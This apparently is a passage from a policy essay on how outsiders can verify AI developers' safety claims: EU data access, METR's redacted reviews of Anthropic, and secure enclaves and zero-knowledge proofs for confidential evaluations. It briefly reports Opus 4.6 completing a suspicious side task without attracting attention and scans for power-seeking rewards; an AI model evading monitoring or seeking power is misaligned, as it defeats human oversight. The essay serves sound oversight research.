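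Researchers will then be able to request internal data about ChatGPT, but it is unclear how much of the service the duty covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations involve no search. The Commission did not separate the two functions. Its designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messages. However, a company must also assess risks from "related systems", and the ordinary chat function may count as one.

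If the Act covers ChatGPT's chat function, a psychologist could ask for figures on how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers, because the Act names risks to minors and to mental well-being. If the Act covers only search, the same psychologist might get data about how ChatGPT picks its sources. The right to collect public data will help less than it does with social media, since most of ChatGPT's answers appear only to the person who asked.

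Even under the broader reading, researchers would have to link their request to a risk within the EU that the Act covers. An accident during an internal test, like the one at Hugging Face, might not qualify. A researcher who applied in January 2027 could also wait until about September if OpenAI used every stage of the objection procedure.

### What AI developers offer researchers

Until the duty takes effect, outside researchers depend on what AI developers choose to give them. Programmes open to ordinary academics have mostly provided free use of a model. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credit, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has given similar credit for safety research. For comparison, METR's analysis of the Hugging Face records used about 400 times as much processing as $1,000 would buy.

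Such credit makes research cheaper but lets researchers see little that a paying customer could not. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this access falls below AL1, because researchers test the model after its release and with the public safeguards switched on. The safeguards can hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. Such a programme shows that a developer supports research, but not that outsiders can check its claims about logs, training data or weights.

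Researchers who test safeguards also risk losing their accounts, because their questions can look like an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who do such work in good faith. That promise would barely affect a developer's confidentiality, because it would not give researchers access to anything new.

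Developers give deeper access mainly to a few organisations they select, including the reviewers who now work inside some companies. This selection limits the risk of leaks, but it leaves a researcher with a good question and no relationship with the company with no one to appeal to. The EU's procedure has delays, but it lets that researcher apply to a regulator.

### Studying logs without releasing them

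Developers can also study their own logs and publish aggregate results. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), whose authors all or mostly work at Anthropic, describes a system for this. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary without personal details. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few users. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Anthropic's staff can browse the results without reading the conversations.

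The first published results from Clio covered a million conversations with Claude, in which writing and fixing software was the most common use. Clio also helped staff find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation looked suspicious, but many followed the same pattern. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, Clio recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

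The rule about small groups protects privacy but hinders safety research. If one person uses a model to plan an attack, that conversation belongs to a group too small to appear in the results. Clio also gives no mathematical guarantee that nothing private gets through. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), at Google, designed an alternative called *Urania* that uses differential privacy to provide one, though its results are somewhat less detailed.

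OpenAI has published similar work. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used models to sort about a million conversations by subject and purpose, and they say that no researcher read the messages. By mid-2025, more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted this kind of information from its logs, although they would have had to trust their opponent's figures. Outsiders can check one part of the study, which compared the models' labels with people's labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to publication.

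Some published totals bear directly on safety. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was more than a million people. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this uncomfortable figure. It warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate considerably.

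Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves some danger. A sensitive detector that catches 90% of these conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 10.9 conversations per 1,000, eleven times the true number. A stricter detector that catches only half of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 will flag about 0.6 per 1,000. A developer's choice of detector could therefore change the reported figure by a factor of 18, even though the logs are the same.

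A reviewer who knows the detector's error rates can correct the figure. If the detector catches a share *c* of the dangerous conversations, wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones and flags a share *r* overall, the true share is (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*). For the sensitive detector, this gives (0.0109 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.001, which matches the true share. But when false alarms outnumber real cases, a small error in *f* can greatly change the result. If the reviewer took *f* to be 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would roughly double.

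The reviewer therefore needs to know *f* very accurately, which takes a lot of labelled conversations. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. A developer could run its detector on public conversations from WildChat and let outsiders check the labels, without exposing its customers' conversations. WildChat's users may not be typical, so the reviewer would also want someone to check a smaller sample of the real logs.

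## Can an outside reviewer vouch for what the public may not see?

Nobody can correct a developer's count of dangerous conversations without reading some of the real ones. A common proposal is to have a trusted reviewer from outside the company read the withheld material in confidence and report publicly on it. The public must then trust that the reviewer is honest and skilled, and that the company let it publish what it found. METR has probably done more of this work in public than anyone else. The redactions hardly mattered in one of its 2026 reviews, but they covered most of the important evidence in a later report.

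### Four tests of a redaction

METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four tests in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It used them again in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6, acting on its own, would contribute to a later catastrophe:

1. Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
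2. Justification: does the reason it gave in public fit the passage?
3. Balance: is there a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: does any redaction bear on the reviewer's own disagreements with the report?

A company can pass the first two tests by withholding a short passage and labeling it honestly, even if the public badly needs to read it. The other two tests are meant to catch such cases, though balance is a matter of opinion.

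METR's test of materiality is also narrower than asking whether the withheld information would change a reader's conclusion. Suppose a hidden passage contains the best evidence that a model is safe. A reviewer who reads it may come to agree with the company, and the passage then has no bearing on any disagreement between them. A reader who hasn't seen the passage could still reasonably be unconvinced. METR partly makes up for this by telling readers how much the hidden text influenced its own conclusions.

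The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection". METR was a little generous in accepting all four labels, since it noted that one passage contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The difference could matter under California's law, which lets developers redact trade secrets but not everything that is commercially sensitive.

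Anthropic removed the fifth passage for "public safety reasons". METR would have written "public safety and operational security reasons", presumably because the passage also concerned Anthropic's defences.

METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one of them with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

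This result is useful because readers learn that the redactions were few, that the stated reasons were roughly true and that one redaction removed somewhat too much, without Anthropic having to publish any of the hidden text.

### What the black bars did not cover

In the same review, information that Anthropic had left out of its report mattered more than the redactions. The company privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers changed METR's ratings. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first rated the published account of this scan a "significant" problem. It lowered the rating to "minor" after Anthropic sent more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that people had reviewed those tasks instead.

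Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR privately that these experiments had flaws and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had mistakes nobody had caught.

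METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left such things out of the report. It took the same approach to the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions there, but that the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

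So a low number of redactions says little about how much a company has kept back, because it counts only what somebody wrote into the report and then removed. A reviewer could put the same four questions to the omissions it knows about. (Whether it knows about all of them is a separate problem.)

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens (the units in which companies sell model use), which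 METR mostly used to analyse the data.

METR called its access unprecedented, and Anthropic had even shown it forecasts of a future model's scores. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

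The main evidence that readers can see is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' are.

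A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe either that the pace had nearly doubled or that it had risen by less than half. Someone who had seen the rest of the evidence might be able to say which is more likely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR kept the rights to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says this table and remarks elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

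The table serves some of the same purpose as a Vaughn index, the itemised list of withheld records that American agencies give to courts. It has the advantage of being written by someone other than the party withholding the information, but that party could also restrict what the author wrote in it.

The four tests show how far this case was from the one in March:

| Test | Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
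|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five passages in Anthropic's own report | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in METR's report |
| Stated justification | Intellectual property (four passages), public safety (one) | Confidential information that could speed up other developers |
| Balance | METR found all five reasonable, but thought part of one publishable | Hard for outsiders to judge without the text |
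| Materiality | Little influence on METR's conclusions | Covers much of what METR's conclusions rested on |

In November readers had to take METR's word for the finding itself, which required much more trust than taking its word in March that the hidden passages were unimportant.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace of AI R&D from rising further over the next year. This is one of the most consequential findings, but it has the least public evidence behind it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks, which a government deciding how urgently to act would want to read first.

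Readers also tend to guess at what has been withheld. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain. Brinsa notes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment supported the estimate of about two, so presumably a few did not. An outside expert who read the same evidence might have agreed with those few.

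Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. If the alternative was no report, he is right to accept them, because Anthropic had no legal duty to give METR access.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also showed that the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was less confident than the public one, which said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. The private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below two and called it more likely to be too high than too low, which supports the public claim. But according to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

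Whether the difference between 1.97 and two matters depends on what a reader wanted to know, and many wanted to know whether Anthropic had reached a point at which it had promised to take more care. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

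METR found this gap by comparing the two versions. A reviewer who checked only the labels on redactions could have missed it, because a label can be accurate while the remaining text gives the wrong impression. Anthropic could have redacted METR's account of the private version but, to its credit, left the main points in.

### Parliament asks for the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete November report and gave the company a week. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wanted either the full text or an explanation of each redaction. His committee was already examining AI security. In September it had invited four AI companies to a hearing where it might ask whether such companies should decide for themselves if their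 models need independent testing (UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)).

He got neither. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, so Anthropic was "not able" to give it to the committee (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

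The letter openly states the drawbacks of secrecy, but its reason does not support its conclusion. Other developers could use the information if the committee published it, but not if the committee read it in private and nobody leaked it. METR's staff had read the same evidence, so Anthropic had no blanket objection to showing it to outsiders.

In a second letter sent the same day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) recognised the case against publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that it "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

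A better argument for Anthropic than the one in its letter is that a parliamentary committee is a riskier recipient than METR. Its members are politicians, it has no secure computers for this kind of material, and MPs cannot be sued for what they say in Parliament, so a confidentiality agreement would be hard to enforce. These reasons are stronger against giving the committee a copy than against letting one or two technical advisers read the report in a room at Anthropic's London office and tell the committee whether the redactions seem justified.

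The refusal also conflicts with what the company wants from lawmakers. White mentions in the letter that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Lawmakers can't set or enforce that limit without knowing how to measure the speed of self-improvement, and the hidden parts of METR's report contain some of the best evidence on how to do so.

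Select committees can formally order witnesses to produce documents, but Parliament has little practical power to enforce such an order, especially when the documents are abroad. The US Congress has more power to enforce its orders. Mowshowitz urged Congress to read the full report and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

### Who may cut what

METR's freedom to publish varied a good deal during 2026. In September METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's documentation for the model. The October review of the misalignment section of the August risk report came out under terms that let Anthropic veto it entirely. Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes after hearing from the company, and improved part of their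 method, but changed no conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

Anthropic announced those terms on 15 October. Six METR staff have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, but it can require narrow redactions.

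Much depends on what "narrow" means. The November assessment began two months before the announcement and let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it may be a poor guide to how the company will use its new powers. But it does show that a company could remove most of a report's evidence through a series of narrow redactions, if it can fairly say that each important figure would help a rival.

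OpenAI announced its own terms in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. "Confidential" covers almost everything inside a company, so on paper its power to redact is wider than Anthropic's. A delay does little harm to a study of long-term trends, but a warning about a new model loses most of its value if it comes out after the model's release.

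Under both sets of terms, the company decides what to redact. The EU's procedure for social media data is better on this point because a regulator decides whether the company's objection is good enough.

If the company keeps that power, the reviewer must have the right to say how the cuts affected its findings. METR treats this right as part of its general approach, and also used it at OpenAI, in its report on the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly states that, except where it notes otherwise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not redacted anything else important to the conclusions. A review without such a statement could be worse than none, since readers would take a censored report for a complete one.

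Anthropic presents its arrangements partly as fulfilling a promise it made by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's summary of the pledge doesn't specify what the evaluators may see or publish, so a developer could arguably keep the pledge by commissioning a private memo.

Reviewers can't check some facts, whatever the terms of the review. METR did not run the scan of Anthropic's training tasks, so it had to take the 4% failure rate from the company. In such cases, a company attestation, which is a formal written statement that a fact is true, is better than an email. The reviewer should ask for one whenever a conclusion depends on something it can't check, and publish it next to that conclusion. A developer that signs a false attestation about catastrophic risk could violate California's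 ban on misleading statements, so its lawyers have a reason to check the fact before anyone signs.

### Can METR afford to be rude?

Anthropic's stated criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It took no payment for the November assessment, and in August it said that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months (METR). METR acknowledges that AI companies give it free use of their models, but it could pay for much of that use itself. Even at list prices, the processing it used on the Hugging Face records would have cost less than 1% of those commitments.

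Access is harder to replace, because only Anthropic can let METR work inside Anthropic. A reviewer that embarrasses a developer may not be invited back, and it can understand this without an explicit threat. Working with several developers helps, since no single one can end METR's work, but they could all come to prefer gentler reviewers. Of the proposed remedies, only a legal right of entry, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act, would remove the problem.

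So far, METR seems willing to criticize. In May, METR (2026) published a harsh review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found that the argument relied on a staff survey too small and too crudely worded to prove much. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error the public could hardly have caught. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

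On the other hand, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of these cases, judging the risk low or very low in its reviews of the February report, the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and the August section on automated research. The risk may really have been low, but a reviewer would produce the same record if it criticised the reasoning freely but never challenged a conclusion when doing so would cost the company money. The real test of the arrangement will come when a reviewer believes a model is too dangerous to release and the company has already planned the launch.

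Social ties worry some critics more than money does. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. People in this small field have often worked together, shared funders or lived in the same few neighbourhoods, and they may judge one another's motives kindly without noticing.

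This concern is fair, and using more than one kind of reviewer would address it better than excluding everyone who knows someone at an AI company, because hardly anyone else can yet read the evidence. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture comes from a very different social world, but its commercial partnership with Anthropic gives it a different conflict of interest. Two reviewers with different conflicts, writing separate reports on the same evidence, would be more convincing than either alone. Apparently no second reviewer of this kind has read the evidence behind METR's November assessment.

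### Small visits and private judgement

METR's reviews also cover less than their titles might suggest. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten working days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The November assessment went much deeper but examined only one question.

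A narrow review is respectable when the reviewer states its limits, as METR did in each case. It becomes a problem when a company or newspaper treats it as a general certificate of safety. METR anticipated this, and several years ago it published a clarification that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

The most far-reaching objection comes from Cotra, who works at METR. In September she argued, in a personal capacity, that people were asking outside evaluators to "verify" safety claims too early. The science of whether AI systems might escape human control is young and has no settled ways to measure the risk, and the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. An evaluator that examines a company from the inside and gives a verdict is therefore offering its own judgement on questions about which experts disagree.

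She proposes that investigators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust their honesty but can check their scientific judgement for themselves. She expects three benefits. Rival companies could learn from one another's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the argument on equal terms. Everyone could see which evaluators are good, which would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient one.

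She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal, even though METR kept its prompts and code private. The November assessment, which came six weeks after she wrote, was much further from it.

The first benefit Cotra describes is that rivals can learn from what evaluators publish, whereas Anthropic made the redactions to stop rivals learning. These aims conflict only partly, because Cotra was thinking mostly of safety practices, such as how a company monitors its agents, while the November redactions concerned how a company makes progress faster. Rivals make the world safer by copying safety practices, but probably not by copying ways to speed up progress. A single document can contain both kinds of information, and a company deserves suspicion if it redacts its safety practices by citing the danger of revealing how it makes progress faster.

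A reviewer that really can't publish its evidence can still let the public test its judgement by making predictions. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before implies roughly how well the next models should score, and the public will eventually see some of those scores. In its March review, METR admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer with a long list of predictions that came true would have earned some trust for those that nobody can check. METR's list is still short, and nobody wants to test a forecast about catastrophe by waiting to see whether it comes true.

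### Assurance levels

Readers could compare reviews more easily if each were rated for thoroughness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The first covers audits of a particular system over a limited time. The fourth requires continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

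METR's work is hard to place on this scale. The Mythos 5.1 summary probably belongs near the bottom. METR had much deeper access for the November assessment, but only for a limited time, on one question and with data that Anthropic supplied, so that assessment falls well short of the top. A reviewer that a determined company could mislead can still be very useful if the company is honest, and with a rating, readers would know that they are relying on that honesty.

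Cotra's objection applies here too. The paper defines auditing as checking a developer's claims and judging its practices against relevant standards, and she thinks neither the claims nor the standards are good enough yet. A high level would show that the auditor was hard to fool about the facts, but not that anyone knows which facts make a model safe.

The levels also measure only how much the auditor saw, but a reader needs to know how much the public saw. If most of the evidence is public, a modest level of assurance may be enough, because other people can catch the auditor's mistakes. If the company redacts most of it, nobody else can catch them, so the audit should reach a higher level before readers rely on it. By that standard, the acceleration assessment needed much stronger assurance than the Opus 4.6 review, in which Anthropic had hidden only five minor passages.

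## Can a question be answered without the asker seeing the artifact?

A reviewer like METR has to read the evidence before vouching for it, and readers then have to trust the reviewer. Some questions can be answered without anyone outside the company reading the evidence, because an outsider can send in a test and get back only the answer, as OpenSAFELY's users do with patient records. But an AI company usually controls the computer that runs the test, so the outsider can't tell what was actually run.

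Two technologies let a developer answer questions about an artifact without showing it to the asker. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement about hidden data is true, which reveals nothing else about the data. Enclaves add little computation and already work on commercial models, but their users have to trust the hardware. Proofs don't require that trust, but they take much more computation.

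### Evaluators have secrets too

A set of test questions loses much of its value once a model has trained on it, because a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. An evaluator that tests a commercial model over the internet sends its questions to the developer in readable form and has to trust the developer's promise not to keep them. Even an honest developer may accidentally include them in its training data. In 2024, Xu and others found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

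The evaluator could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps both the questions and the weights secret, because the model answers the questions inside an enclave that neither side can look into.

### How an enclave earns trust

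The owner of an ordinary computer can read whatever is in its memory, and can claim to have run one program while running another. An enclave deals with both problems through a chain of steps:

1. Memory encryption: the chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. Measurement: as each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the layer below computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
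3. Hardware attestation: the chip puts the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a key that derives from secret numbers burned in at the factory. The manufacturer publishes certificates, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
4. Reproducible builds: a fingerprint does not reveal which program produced it. The programmers therefore publish their source code in a form that anyone can turn into an identical program with an identical fingerprint.
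5. Verification: before sending any data, each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
6. Approval: each side uploads its code and its secret material, and nothing runs until both have approved the code.
7. Release: the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it, and shuts down.

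If the operator has substituted a different program, only one honest person needs to rebuild the published version and announce the mismatch to expose it. The lowest layers are an exception, because Intel and AMD keep their chips' firmware code secret. Users have to trust the manufacturer for those layers, though a checker can refuse any firmware older than a version it considers safe.

Approval is harder when the code itself is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues address this by breaking the code into small operations. A model consists mostly of elementary steps, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and the programs for those steps are public. A developer can black out parts of its code, and software then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can therefore accept the hidden parts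 without reading them.

The developer can also supply a mock model so that the evaluator can write and debug its test beforehand, much as researchers try a program on dummy records before sending it to run on real medical records. One side has to launch the enclave and pay for it, and that side can switch the machine off but has no other special power.

### Testing Gemini behind two curtains

In the main pilot, Google DeepMind supplied its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and were drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, ran the evaluation. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions,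 meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The MLCommons test ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics chip with 80 GB of memory, in a Google Cloud machine whose Intel processor encrypted the rest of the memory. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing a 2023 article by Nvidia engineers. Legal agreements and code review were a greater burden than computing.

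The pilot shows that a large developer will put a commercial model into an enclave with questions the developer cannot see. It is weaker evidence that the evaluators could have caught a dishonest developer. Running the model using only public operations would have taken Google a lot of extra engineering, so AVERI could not inspect or automatically check all of the code. AVERI knew this when it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system either, because each build requires private signing keys. Google also owned the building that housed the enclave, and its services signed and verified the attestation report.

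People from all the participating organisations wrote the paper. It discloses these gaps but omits Gemini's scores. The omission is odd for an evaluation, though the purpose was to test the method.

In an earlier and much smaller pilot in 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the software for such tests, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. They ran GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, on five rows of a biology dataset. The setup worked, but because the model was public, the developer had nothing to keep secret. The pilot therefore could not show that a company would trust an enclave with secret weights.

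### How much can a score give away?

A developer might accept the enclave and still worry that the result itself will reveal something about the weights. The number of possible results limits how much it can reveal. A test of 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, has 1,001 possible scores, from 0 to 1,000. The score can therefore carry at most log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97 bits of information about anything in the enclave, however the test is designed.

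Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, which take up around 1.6 trillion bits even when compressed to 4 bits each. If every test revealed 10 new bits of those compressed weights, copying them would take 160 billion tests.

A result with *N* possible values reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, and the limit for several results is the sum of their individual limits. If the evaluator wants separate scores for 20 subjects with 50 questions each, each score has 51 possible values (0 to 50), so the total is at most 20 × log₂ 51, or about 113 bits. The developer discloses slightly more than it would with a single overall score, and the evaluator learns which subjects the model is weak in.

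The calculation assumes that no other information gets out. Error messages, the time a test takes and a decision to stop it early all carry information. The two sides can prevent most of these leaks by fixing the running time in advance and allowing only one kind of error message.

Even a one-bit answer can reveal an important secret, such as whether a model passed a test of its ability to help build a weapon, or whether a named person asked a chatbot about an illness. Limiting the length of the answer protects something very large, like a set of weights. To protect anything smaller, the developer has to check the question as well as the answer's length, which is one reason for both sides to approve the code.

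The limit is much weaker when the enclave releases free text. Suppose it releases the model's written answers to the 1,000 questions, at 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a token can carry up to 17.6 bits, and the answers together can carry up to 8.8 million bits, or about 0.0006% of the size of Maverick's weights. According to Rinberg, a researcher at Anthropic, the company limits how much data can leave its systems because weights are so much larger than text. But 8.8 million bits could easily hold a confidential report or the evaluator's entire set of questions. A rival would also want the answers for distillation, which does not require the weights.

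In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them by hand, so the ten-bit limit did not apply. Google had little to lose from this, because it had been selling the model's answers to the public since 2025. For an unreleased model, the two sides could put a second model in the enclave to grade the answers and release only the total score. The evaluator would then need to know how often the grader makes mistakes.

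### Attacks on enclaves

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published several attacks on enclaves, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Together, they defeated protections in Intel and AMD server processors. The TEE.fail researchers also obtained keys that the chips use to sign attestation reports, so they could produce a valid report for software that was not running in an enclave. Nvidia's protected graphics chips were affected too, because they work with the processor next to them. The equipment was cheap, but the attacker needed physical access to the machine.

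Chip makers generally do not promise to stop such attacks. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's declared protection for the H100, the chip in the Gemini pilot, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) still listed the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to indirect snooping among the things attestation users must take on trust.

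The 2025 attacks suggest that a company with the machine in its own building, some skill and a modest budget might be able to break an enclave's guarantees without the chip manufacturer's help. Trask and colleagues' argument that a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer is therefore too optimistic. Nobody has suggested that Google tried to break an enclave, and a large company that did so would risk a scandal to obtain some test questions. But an evaluator that expects a developer to cheat should not rely on an enclave in that developer's data centre.

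The same attacks give the developer very little reason to refuse if it hosts the enclave, because the weights stay in its own building and the evaluator never gets near the hardware. The evaluator bears nearly all the risk, since its questions might leak or the attestation might be false. If the evaluator or a third company hosts the machine, the developer would be right to worry, because the weights would be on someone else's premises and nobody can undo a theft of weights.

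A data centre that neither side controls, with guards whom both sides trust, would reduce the danger for each. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious remedy, which is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. Any attempt to open the case would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key. They want the design to withstand tampering by governments as well as companies, but admit that several technical problems remain. For now, an attested score is good evidence if the developer may have been careless, and still decent evidence if the developer may be mildly dishonest.

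### Proving an answer without trusting the machine

A zero-knowledge proof works no matter who owns the computer. For a language model, it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from switching to different weights later.
2. It runs the model on a question and records the intermediate numbers in the calculation.
3. It produces a proof that these numbers follow from one another as the model's design requires, and that the weights match the commitment.
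4. Anyone with the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof can check it on an ordinary computer, without seeing the weights.

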